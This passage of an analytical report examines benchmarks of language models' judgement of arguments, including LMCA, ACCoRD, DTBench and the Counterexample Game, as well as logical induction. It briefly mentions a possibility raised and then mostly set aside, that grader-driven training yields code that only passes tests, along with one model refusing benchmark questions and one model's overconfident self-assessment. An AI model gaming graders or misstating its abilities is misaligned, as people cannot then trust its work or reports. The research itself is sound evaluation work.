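The agents may also have lacked context that people on a project take for granted. When METR considered this in 2025, its staff read every task and concluded that none needed private information. The two projects also hold all their discussions in public. Missing facts are therefore an unlikely explanation, but a maintainer's unwritten preferences are harder to rule out. Models in the 2026 study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and does not claim to have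 found a limit on what the models can do.

Some of the faults did not come from missing context. In 2025, METR told the agent to run the projects' own formatting checks, but about three quarters of its attempts had formatting or typing errors. Kirgis and colleagues set a page limit, and both papers ran onto a tenth page although NeurIPS allows nine. A program can check either requirement in seconds. These agents had trouble keeping track of many requirements at once, including ones that are easy to verify, so not every failure in expert review reflects the lack of a separate ability that programs can't check.

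Another possibility is that models learn low standards from automatic graders. Training that rewards code only for passing tests doesn't teach a model to document it. Such training would explain the faults that METR found in working code. It explains the research agents' behaviour less well. They could have exaggerated their results to win over the AI reviewers, but they dropped claims that their evidence didn't support, then stopped work while those reviewers were still recommending rejection. A model that had learned only to satisfy its grader would presumably have kept going. However, none of these studies compared models with different training, so they can't rule this explanation out.

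Poor judgement best explains the failures of the two research papers, although it is hard to say what kind. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call it a lack of creativity, poor reasoning or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. The agents' own reviews complicate this explanation, because one included a complaint close to the human expert's objection, that the personas agent had chosen "the friendliest possible case" for its traits. But that complaint appeared among many minor ones, and the agent gave them all similar weight.

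So the same model could find the decisive objection without recognizing that it was decisive, or it may have recognized this but had no better design to offer. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by telling an agent which objection matters most and giving it time to start again. If it then designed a good experiment, its main weakness would be weighing criticisms, but if it only added another caveat, the problem would be coming up with a better design.

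## How well models judge arguments that have no answer key

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is a collection of expert-rated arguments that Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and their team built. It tests how well models weigh criticisms, separately from other research skills. A model reads an argument and a criticism of it, then rates how much the criticism weakens the argument. The model's score depends on how closely its ratings match those of experts.

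### From a critique to a score

Cooper and colleagues call the text a position and the criticism a critique. They took most of the positions from books, magazines, blogs and online forums, on subjects including decision theory, AI safety and voting systems. Models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version. The current version has 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, according to Epoch AI, and at least one expert has rated each critique on seven dimensions.

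| Dimension | What the expert rates from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique asserts is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can work out what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument |
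| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength have a numerical meaning. Suppose a position argues that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50% chance of being true, and that either one would establish Z. Z then has a 75% chance. If X were false, the chance of Z would fall to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique makes X half as likely, its strength is 0.5. The product, 1/6, is the share of the position that the critique refutes.

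The team compares raters using only the product of centrality and strength, because the split between the two is often arbitrary. Suppose a critique shows that approval voting lacks some property that voting systems don't need. One expert may see it as a failed attack on the whole system, while another sees it as a successful proof of something unimportant. They would disagree about centrality and strength but agree that the product is low.

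The expert starts from this product, then adjusts the overall rating for insight, clarity and mistakes. Appeals to authority get no credit, and neither do points that anyone who held the position would already know. For example, a critic of causal decision theory who only observes that people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem end up poorer may be making such a point.

### A critique that only looks decisive

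Philosophers have long argued about whether purely factual premises can ever establish a moral conclusion. One position in the dataset claims to have done it:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. Premise 1 is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thought that nobody has any moral obligations could accept it, just as someone who doesn't believe in ghosts can accept that Tom does. According to another critique, the "ought" is in premise 2, because calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true means, among other things, that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and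 1.

Claude Opus 4 gave the failed critique a score of 0.9. Its response noted that premise 1 describes somebody's belief, which is why the critique fails, but still concluded that the premise "smuggles in" moral content. Cooper and colleagues regard this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. When they put examples of rated critiques in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these mistakes.

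The team's 2025 paper measures mistakes in two ways. The rating error is a weighted average of the differences between the model's ratings and the expert's. The overall rating gets half the weight, the product of centrality and strength a fifth, correctness and clarity a tenth each, and the other two dimensions a twentieth each. (For very unclear critiques, only clarity and the overall rating count.) Opus 4 was off by 0.9 on the overall rating, by 0.9 on the product and by 1 on correctness, so its rating error here was

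0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73

Its average over the whole dataset was 0.242.

The ranking error compares critiques of the same position. If a model puts two of them in the wrong order, the error is the difference between the expert's two ratings. If it rates them equally, the error is half that difference. Cooper rated the two critiques above at 0 and 1, so a model that rated the failed one higher would get the largest possible error. But a model that gave the failed critique 0.9 and the good one 0.95 would get no error, even though its rating of the failed critique was 0.9 too high.

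The current LMCA score is a correlation with the experts' overall ratings, so it also fails to penalize a model that rates every critique too high by the same amount. The team accepted this because the average overall rating is only a little above 0.3, and a model can reduce its rating error a good deal just by rating most critiques low by default, which isn't the skill the team wants to measure.

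### The ceiling of 85 and what the ratings rest on

Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would score about 85 on LMCA rather than 100, because the experts' ratings are noisy. In the textbook model of measurement error, each rating is a true value plus random noise. If two experts' ratings correlate at *r*, a judge who knew the true values would correlate with either expert at √*r*. A ceiling of 0.85 therefore corresponds to an *r* of about 0.72. On these assumptions, a second expert would score about 72, so a model that scored 80 would agree with the first expert more closely than the second expert does.

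In 2025, no model matched Cooper's first ratings as closely as Oesterheld did. On the 209 critiques that both of them had rated, Oesterheld's rating error was 0.139 and GPT-5's was 0.208.

The experts also tested how much discussion would reduce their disagreement. Four of them independently rated 52 critiques, two others rated some of these, and the group then talked for seven or eight hours. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. One exception concerned a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't reduce a person's freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. The critique compared someone born without legs to someone whose government had removed their legs at birth, and argued that it would be odd to call only the first person free to walk. Cooper rated the critique 0.35 overall, and three colleagues rated it between 0.70 and 0.78. They differed about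 how convincing the comparison feels, and there is no obvious way to settle that.

This matters more than it would with a larger panel, because Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, so a high LMCA score mostly reflects agreement with one careful person. She also rechecked the ratings where she disagreed most with the best AI judges, which could have moved some of her ratings towards the models' opinions.

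The limitation most relevant to whether there is one capability or several is that a critique's style is correlated with its quality. The model-written critiques in the dataset are mostly weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well by recognising who wrote a critique without following the argument. More capable models are presumably better at recognising style, so LMCA scores could rise with general ability even if judgement did not improve. One check would be to score models only on critiques that other models wrote.

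Scores from different teams are not comparable either. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes how outside researchers using LMCA had to write their own rating prompt, because the LMCA team had not released the one behind its seven-dimension results. They first allowed 1,024 tokens per answer, but most of Qwen3.8-27B's answers were cut off mid-reasoning, so they retested that model with 4,096.

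### The models of 2025

The first published ranking covered models up to GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error, 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, and two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, did no better.

The ranking broadly matched the models' general reputation. The table gives a rough comparison with the ECI for five of the ranked models. The ECI values come from Epoch AI's table of frontier models or from the two models that fix the scale.

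| Model | Release | ECI | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 130 | 0.103 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 0.115 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 0.094 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 0.080 |

Across five models, the rank correlation between ECI and accuracy on LMCA is 0.70. Epoch AI uses the same measure to compare benchmarks, and 0.70 is close to the median of 0.73 for ordinary pairs. But two unrelated rankings of five models would agree at least this well about 12% of the time. The sample also can't separate capability from release date, because the models fall in the same order by ECI as by release date. Controlling for date would require many more models, including several released in the same month. Epoch AI reports ECI scores for 264 models, so a larger comparison should be possible.

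Without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two orders would match perfectly. Its ECI is nearly 13 points below o1's. Epoch AI puts frontier progress at 14 points a year, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost a year behind in general capability, yet it judged arguments at least as well as o1. The difference in ranking error is within the margins, but its rating error was also lower, at 0.290 ± 0.013 against 0.321 ± 0.015 (95% margins). Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the ECI of 130 may belong to the earlier one, which had a rating error of 0.357. If so, the exception would be less striking.

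### What "thinking" added

"Thinking" made little difference to a model's judgements. These are the ranking errors, with 95% margins, for the ten matched pairs:

| Pair | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 ± 0.017 | 0.086 ± 0.018 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 ± 0.017 | 0.094 ± 0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 ± 0.016 | 0.112 ± 0.021 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 ± 0.019 | 0.111 ± 0.019 |
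| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 ± 0.020 | 0.118 ± 0.018 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 ± 0.022 | 0.135 ± 0.021 |
| Qwen3-30B (separate releases) | 0.139 ± 0.022 | 0.138 ± 0.020 |
| Qwen3-4B (separate releases) | 0.142 ± 0.017 | 0.149 ± 0.021 |
| Mistral Medium and Magistral Medium | 0.145 ± 0.022 | 0.141 ± 0.022 |
| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 0.165 ± 0.024 | 0.150 ± 0.020 |

The overlapping margins in each row are weak evidence that thinking makes no difference, because both versions judged the same critiques and probably had trouble with the same ones. The average over all ten pairs is more informative. Thinking lowered the ranking error by 0.001, with a 95% range from 0.005 worse to 0.007 better if the pairs are treated as a random sample. Even an improvement of 0.007 would be small compared with about a year of progress between models, since GPT-5's error was 0.066 lower than GPT-4o's.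 In the six pairs where only a setting changed, the gains and losses cancel out exactly.

Even the "without thinking" versions reasoned before answering. The prompt told every model to think step by step before giving a number, as Opus 4 did at some length for Aunt Dahlia. The comparison is therefore between about a page of reasoning and much longer reasoning.

Cooper and colleagues guessed that thinking didn't help because models had learned it on mathematics and code. That is hard to reconcile with the top of their own ranking, where GPT-5, o3-pro and o3, which all reason at length before answering, came first, second and fourth. OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason this way, and o3's ranking error was 0.094, compared with 0.127 for GPT-4.1. Among the small models released the same week, o4-mini, which reasons, had an error of 0.104, and GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't,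 had 0.128. Both differences are larger than any in the table of matched pairs.

At OpenAI, the models with reasoning training were clearly better at judging arguments. The training may not be the cause, because OpenAI could have started from a better base model or trained its reasoning models on much more than mathematics and code. Long reasoning was evidently not necessary to judge well, since Opus 4.1 came third without it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no thinking mode, matched GPT-5 mini at 0.103.

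The six pairs with a changed setting don't show which of these explanations is right, because turning off thinking doesn't undo the training. Practice on code might have made Opus 4.1 better at judging arguments with thinking on or off.

### The index of August 2026

In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA with ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's answers are logically consistent, and DTBench, which tests reasoning about decision theory:

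CRI = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

The team rescales each score so that guessing gives 0. A perfect judge would get about 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two, so the index's estimated ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 20 + 20 = 91. Claude Opus 5 had the highest index of the models evaluated by August 10, at 73.6 ± 2.1.

Models have almost no room left to improve on DTBench. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly. Guessing gets 40%, according to Epoch AI, so that score is about 97 on the rescaled version. Nearly all further progress on the index will have to come from LMCA and ACCoRD. The team loosely expects LMCA to start saturating around August 2027 if scores keep rising at the roughly constant rate seen since late 2024.

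The index is also a rough measure of how well a model judges arguments. A model with perfect scores on the other two benchmarks could score 73.6 on the index with an LMCA score of only 56.

Anthropic's Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many external benchmarks, but not on the index. A model that is ahead on coding and mathematics but behind on arguments is what one would expect if these abilities were partly separate.

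Fable 5 may be further behind Opus 5 than its LMCA score suggests, because it refused some of the questions and the team used Opus 5's answers in their place. Substituting answers from a better judge would hide part of the gap. For example, if Fable 5's own answers scored 70, Opus 5's scored 74 and Fable 5 refused a tenth of the questions, its reported score would be about 70.4. This figure is approximate because an LMCA score is a correlation, not an average.

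But it isn't clear that Fable 5 was the stronger model elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as not more capable overall than Fable 5. However, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article about the release, reports that Opus 5 ranked first on the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's general index, and first by a wide margin on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments. Opus 5 may have led on both kinds of test, depending on which external benchmarks one chooses.

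The Meta and Google cases don't have this complication. Gemini 3.6 Flash belongs to Google's line of smaller, faster models, so a larger Gemini may have better judgement than its coding scores suggest. With margins of about two points, two models from the same company could also easily swap places by chance. The team picked out these three pairs because they had swapped, so the size of the gaps matters more than the number of reversals.

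### Counterexamples that a model accepts too easily

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a case it gets wrong. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models do this repeatedly for 20 everyday concepts. For example, the model gets the definition "A game is an activity done for fun" and proposes a counterexample, such as a professional poker player who is too stressed to enjoy playing. Another copy of the model revises the definition to cover this case, the next copy looks for a counterexample to the new version, and so on.

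The two researchers, one of them a philosopher, and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of the counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the same counterexamples.

These figures, and the researchers' count of the disagreements, are enough to reconstruct all 300 pairs of human and model verdicts:

| | Person accepted | Person rejected |
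|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 accepted | 84 | 96 |
| Opus 4.5 rejected | 12 | 108 |

The person agreed with 90% of Opus 4.5's rejections of counterexamples but only 47% of its acceptances. The automatic tests for code had a similar weakness, since they were nearly always right about bad patches but right only about half the time about good ones.

The people often disagreed with each other too. One definition said that to accuse someone is to say that they did something wrong. The counterexample was a mother who tells her child, "You left the milk out again," and three of the five people thought it refuted the definition. Drucker and Mahowald adjust for chance agreement using kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Opus 4.5 and an individual person gave the same verdict 64% of the time. Their acceptance rates of 60% and 32% would produce 46% agreement by chance,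 so kappa is (64 − 46) / (100 − 46), or about 0.33. The average kappa between two people is about 0.27.

Opus 4.5 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. It ranked counterexamples fairly well, but its standard for accepting one was much too low. LMCA's correlation score would mostly not reflect this fault, because it measures how well a model ranks critiques, whatever standard the model applies. Someone who asks a model whether an objection succeeds also needs that standard to be right.

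One of the disputed counterexamples was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people said this isn't a game. Opus 4.5 classified it as one, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists. An expert following LMCA's rubric would have given no credit for that appeal to authority.

### Writing arguments as opposed to judging them

LMCA's contribution to the CRI reflects only how well models judge arguments, not how well they write them. Someone can be good at judging objections but rarely think of any. Cooper and colleagues have a method for testing how well models write critiques, and they hope to add it to the index. A model writes a new critique of a position that already has rated critiques, and another model rates the new one after reading the rubric and the existing ratings. The team finds these ratings fairly accurate.

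When experts rated critiques that models had written for the 2025 dataset, they noticed that a model would occasionally make a correct point, apparently by accident, and then show that it hadn't understood the point. This makes written arguments harder to grade than ratings, because the expert has to decide how much credit such a point deserves.

In the Counterexample Game, models' objections soon got worse. By its own generous standard, Opus 4.5 judged 69% of its first counterexamples valid, but only 17% to 30% of those from rounds six to ten. In longer chains, where models from three companies took turns, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds, mostly because the models added special cases. Opus 4.5's ratings of the definitions' accuracy stopped improving after the second round, and seeing the earlier rounds didn't help.

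Some decline was expected, since good counterexamples should become rarer as a definition improves, but the decline continued after these definitions stopped improving. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that the repairs often addressed problems that didn't exist. They did not test people over ten quick rounds, and people might get stuck too.

Better judgement would raise the share of good counterexamples. In the sample of 60, about 32% were good by the average person's standard. If Opus 4.5 had discarded the ones it rejected before anyone repaired the definition, that share would have risen to 47%. If it had also made half as many false acceptances, the share would have been 84 out of 132, or 64%. A model that can tell good objections from bad ones can write many and keep the best, so its writing improves with its judging, as long as it thinks of a good objection at least once.

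A sound argument may also be one the model remembers. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took well-known arguments from encyclopedia articles on ethics, removed either the conclusion or the premises, and had the model supply the missing part. One argument involved the experience machine, an imagined device that guarantees maximum pleasure but cuts its user off from reality. If it is rational to refuse the machine, the argument goes, pleasure can't be the only thing worth having for its own sake.

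Scores were low at first, between 0.39 and 0.51 on a scale where 1 means the model gave all the right statements and no others. Much of the shortfall was due to format, because models listed too many statements. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises an argument had, its score on recovering premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66. When they removed the source text and asked models for the conclusion from the premises alone, scores barely fell and often rose. Kierans and colleagues conclude that the models already knew these arguments. An essay that explains the experience machine correctly is therefore little evidence that its author, human or AI, could have invented the thought experiment.

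LMCA's writing test uses less familiar material, including blog posts and students' coursework, so memory should help less. But its rubric excludes originality by design. Experts have to rate each critique as if they had never heard it before, so a well-known objection can get the same rating as a new one.

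## Logical uncertainty and decision theory as test cases

LMCA covers many subjects at once, so its scores don't show whether a model that can do the mathematics of a subject can also judge arguments in it. Logical uncertainty and decision theory are good subjects for testing this because both contain problems with exact answers as well as disputes that calculation can't settle.

### An uncomputed digit of pi

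Suppose someone has to give a probability that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7, and has no time to compute it. The sensible answer seems to be 10%, since there are ten possible digits and no reason to favour one. This uncertainty differs from uncertainty about how a hidden coin landed, because anyone could resolve it by calculating for long enough, without having to look at anything.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow the answer of 10%. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, and in standard logic every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfect probabilistic reasoner must then be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoner must give the claim a probability of 0. Both cases require certainty, so the theory is no help to someone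 who doesn't yet know whether the digit is a 7.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) traces awareness of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. A common fix is to apply the rule only after someone has proved that A implies B. That permits the 10%, but it also permits 3% or 90%, so it still gives no guidance before the proof.

### Prices that an efficient trader can't exploit

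Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who gives a statement a probability of 10% must buy or sell shares in it at 10 cents. Each day the reasoner posts new prices, traders place orders, and a slow process proves a few more theorems.

Suppose the reasoner keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears, each share is worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents a day. It risked only the money it spent before the proof. A trader exploits the reasoner if its net worth, under the valuations that the theorems proved so far allow, can grow without limit but can never fall below some fixed floor. The logical induction criterion is that no trader can exploit the reasoner if a computer can work out the trader's strategy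 in polynomial time, which means roughly that the computing time doesn't grow too fast as the days go by.

An older standard of rationality rules out every Dutch book, a set of bets that loses the reasoner money whatever happens. Under logical uncertainty, only someone who knew all of mathematics could meet this standard, because a bookmaker who knows a single theorem that the reasoner doesn't can construct a Dutch book. Limiting the computing power of the traders who bet against the reasoner makes the standard achievable.

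The criterion also implies the 10% probability. If the reasoner kept pricing shares in "this digit is a 7" at 8 cents for late digits of pi, a trader could buy every share, collect $1 about a tenth of the time and make an average of 2 cents per share. If the price stayed at 12 cents, a trader could profit by selling. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits.

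Logical inductors, as Garrabrant and colleagues call reasoners that meet the criterion, learn other patterns too. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The only way to confirm a particular output is to run the program, which takes longer each time. After enough confirmed cases, a logical inductor will assign a high probability to the next output being 0, 1 or 2 long before the program finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

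Constructing such prices requires traders to respond gradually, so that a tiny change in price produces only a tiny change in an order. A trader that would buy a share at 30 cents and sell it at 70 must then do neither at some price in between. Each day, the algorithm adds more traders from a list of all the efficient ones, combines their orders into those of a single "supertrader", and looks for prices at which the supertrader makes no trades. No trader on the list can exploit prices found this way.

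The method would fail if traders could switch abruptly between buying and selling as the price changed. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader bought it at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every price of 50 cents or more, trading would not stop at any price.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It uses computing power inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes.

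### Probabilities for undecided statements

Work on logical uncertainty includes at least three jobs: giving calibrated probabilities to undecided statements, proving theorems about a proposed criterion, and judging whether the criterion captures rational belief. A model could be good at one of these and bad at another.

Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the statements turn out to be true, so about 30% of the statements that a reasoner rates at 30% should be true. Researchers can score this once the answers are known. However, there seems to be no published study scoring a current model's probabilities for mathematical statements that were undecided when the model gave them.

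The closest evidence is about a model's chances of solving problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model gave a probability for each and then spent about three weeks on them. The researchers excluded 13 of the conjectures, mostly because they were already solved or had no clear meaning. These are the results for the other 87:

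| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but it solved 10%. Khaitan and colleagues also report a Brier score of 0.351, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and stating 10% every time about 0.09.

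The probabilities were more useful for ranking. When a solved problem was paired with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher stated probability in 71% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With only nine successes, the standard error of the 71% figure is about 10 percentage points. The problems also weren't all independent, since one argument settled two linked conjectures and another settled three.

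Some of the overconfidence may come from how the model chose the problems. Anyone who picks the most promising-looking items from a long list will tend to pick ones they have overestimated. The model might have been less overconfident about conjectures someone else had picked.

The probability of solving a problem also differs from the probability that a statement is true. A mathematician may be almost certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true and still give herself no chance of proving it. The study therefore shows that the model is poorly calibrated about its own abilities, but it did not test the model's calibration about mathematics.

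### Theorems about a criterion

A theorem about logical inductors says that the price of every statement converges. Suppose a price kept swinging between less than 40 cents and more than 60 cents. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, making at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than the price of one share. That trader would exploit the reasoner, so a logical inductor's prices can't keep swinging this way. The full proof also has to make the trader respond gradually. A program like Lean can check such a proof once someone has written it formally.

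There is good evidence that models can prove new theorems in general. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, all formalised in Lean. With a budget of $50 per attempt, models resolved 147, or 30%. With $200 per attempt, the best model resolved 44% of a random subset of 100. Giving models access to 476,000 research papers didn't help. Adamczewski notes that most of the conjectures had probably received little attention before.

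No comparable benchmark seems to exist for theorems about logical induction, so any claim that models can do this job rests on their results elsewhere in mathematics. The 147 resolved conjectures would also make a good calibration test. Researchers could ask a model that has not seen the solutions to quickly estimate the probability that each conjecture is true, then compare its estimates with the proofs.

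A proof can be correct and still answer the wrong question. For two of the conjectures in the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model found answers that worked only because the written statements left out conditions. In one case, the wording allowed a quantity to be zero, which made an equation impose no real constraint. Lean accepted both answers because they were correct for the statements as written. The researchers excluded them because they didn't answer the questions the conjectures' originators had meant to ask.

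### Whether the criterion is the right one

It isn't clear what would count as a satisfactory solution to logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore list 17 properties that people have wanted in a good reasoner. One is that its beliefs should become consistent in the limit. Another is that it should become certain of a universal claim, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", as it works through every case. They point out that no computable method can have both. A proof can establish that the two properties conflict, but somebody still has to decide which one matters less, and their algorithm lacks the second.

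A more general objection is that a logical inductor would still meet the criterion if someone replaced its first million days of prices with nonsense, because a trader can make only a limited profit from a limited number of bad days. A critic could say that a standard of rationality shouldn't permit a million days of absurd beliefs. A defender could reply that any long-run standard permits this, and that the criterion was never meant to be a complete account. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that it captures part of good reasoning. Deciding how serious this objection is requires conceptual reasoning, much like weighing the objection to causal decision theory.

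No published test seems to measure how well models make such judgements about logical uncertainty. The closest evidence is LMCA, on which models still score well below a perfect judge, but their overall score would hardly change if they were unusually good or bad at this topic.

### Consistency without an answer key

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) is the CRI's test of logical consistency. For example, one copy of a model gives the probability of A, and another copy gives the probability of "A and B". To be consistent, the second probability must not be higher than the first. In other items, models give preference orderings.

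Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.40 and "A and B" a probability of 0.55. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures this kind of inconsistency by the profit that somebody could guarantee by betting at the model's own odds:

profit in an outcome = Σ *b*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for event *i*, *b*ᵢ is the stake (negative for a bet against the event), and *x*ᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A bettor stakes $1 on A and $1 against "A and B":

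| Outcome | Bet on A | Bet against "A and B" | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | +$0.60 | −$0.45 | +$0.15 |
| A true, B false | +$0.60 | +$0.55 | +$1.15 |
| A false | −$0.40 | +$0.55 | +$0.15 |

The model is on the other side of these bets, so it loses at least 15 cents in every outcome. The measure in *Dutch Books for Language Models* puts this guaranteed loss at 7.5 cents per dollar staked.

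Cooper and colleagues report that models generated close to 14,000 consistency constraints of 18 types for ACCoRD, and an automated pipeline checked them. The researchers then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards the CRI. They say the best scores are well below the maximum of 100, and they are very uncertain about when models will reach it.

In the example, at least one of the model's two numbers must be wrong, even though nobody can say which. Consistency on such simple points is therefore necessary for good reasoning, but it isn't sufficient. For a late digit of pi, one reasoner might give each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, while another gives 7 a probability of 90% and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other nine. Both sets add up to 100%, and nobody could construct a Dutch book against either reasoner just from the fact that exactly one digit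 must be right. Yet over many digits, their Brier scores for "this digit is a 7", where lower is better, would be about 0.09 and 0.73.

Random variation between copies of a model can also produce an inconsistent pair of answers. If B is almost certain given A, the two correct probabilities are nearly equal, and a small random difference will often put them in the wrong order. ACCoRD scores may therefore reflect both how much a model's estimates vary and how well it understands the subject.

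### A choice alongside a copy

DTBench tests reasoning about situations in which a model faces a reliable prediction of its behaviour, or interacts with copies or near copies of itself. In a similar problem that isn't from the benchmark, two copies of a model can't communicate, and each can either take $1 for itself or have $3 sent to the other.

Causal decision theory recommends taking the dollar. Neither copy can affect what the other does, and taking leaves a copy $1 better off whatever the other one chooses. Evidential decision theory treats a choice as evidence about the world and recommends the act with the best expected result given that one performs it. Let *s* be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice. Sending is then worth 3*s* dollars, because a copy that sends gets $3 only if the other one sends too. Taking is worth 1 + 3(1 − *s*), because a copy that takes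 gets the extra $3 only if the other one chooses differently. Sending is better when

3*s* > 1 + 3(1 − *s*), or *s* > 2/3

Someone who thinks evidential decision theory is badly mistaken can still agree that it recommends sending when *s* is 0.9, so what the theory recommends is a capability question. Whether a copy ought to send is an attitude question, and decision theorists disagree about it.

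Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the 407 capability questions, and Emery Cooper independently validated all of them. The benchmark follows a 2024 dataset of questions on Newcomb-like problems by Oesterheld and colleagues. The LMCA paper by Cooper and colleagues cites that dataset among projects that use factual questions, such as what a theory recommends, or record which view a model prefers. These projects therefore differ from a collection of rated arguments.

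Claude Fable 5 scored 98% on the capability questions, which means it got about eight wrong. Epoch AI also records how often each model's answers to the attitude questions match evidential decision theory.

### What separates the solved questions from the rest

The same models still have room to improve at judging arguments. Claude Opus 5 has an index of 73.6. If it did as well on DTBench as Fable 5, about 19.3 of those points came from DTBench and the other 54.3 from LMCA and ACCoRD, where a model performing at the estimated ceilings would get 71. On this rough estimate, Opus 5 earned about 76% of the available points on LMCA and ACCoRD, compared with 97% on DTBench. If it instead answered only 90% of the DTBench questions correctly, the first figure would be 80%.

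| Benchmark | What a model produces | Grading | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTBench | A choice from a list | Answer key | 98% |
| ACCoRD | Probabilities or preference orderings | Automatic consistency check | Well below the ceiling of 100 |
| LMCA | Numerical ratings of arguments | Comparison with experts' ratings | Well below the ceiling of about 85 |
| OEIS Open | A formal proof | Lean | 30% at $50 per attempt |

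Ease of checking doesn't explain this pattern by itself. Models are far from perfect on ACCoRD and OEIS Open, even though a program can grade both as reliably as DTBench.

The format of the questions may explain part of the gap. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly with only a vague sense of the answer, while LMCA and ACCoRD require numerical answers, where small random errors lower the score. But GPT-5's ranking error in 2025, which depended only on how it ordered the critiques, was still nearly half that of random ratings. Some of that error came from noise in the experts' ratings, and newer models presumably do better, so this is only a rough comparison with Fable 5's 98%.

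If models' weakness on LMCA extends to decision theory, the subject can't be the whole explanation. But LMCA's overall score also covers ethics, politics and philosophy of mind, so models might already judge decision theory arguments very well and lose points on the other subjects. Separate scores for each subject would show whether they do.

Question selection also contributed to the gap. Cooper and colleagues explain that when they generated critiques for LMCA with language models, they kept some on which their best AI judges disagreed, because those would be hard for models. By contrast, DTBench's capability questions had to have answers that experts agree on, which probably favours questions with a fairly short derivation.

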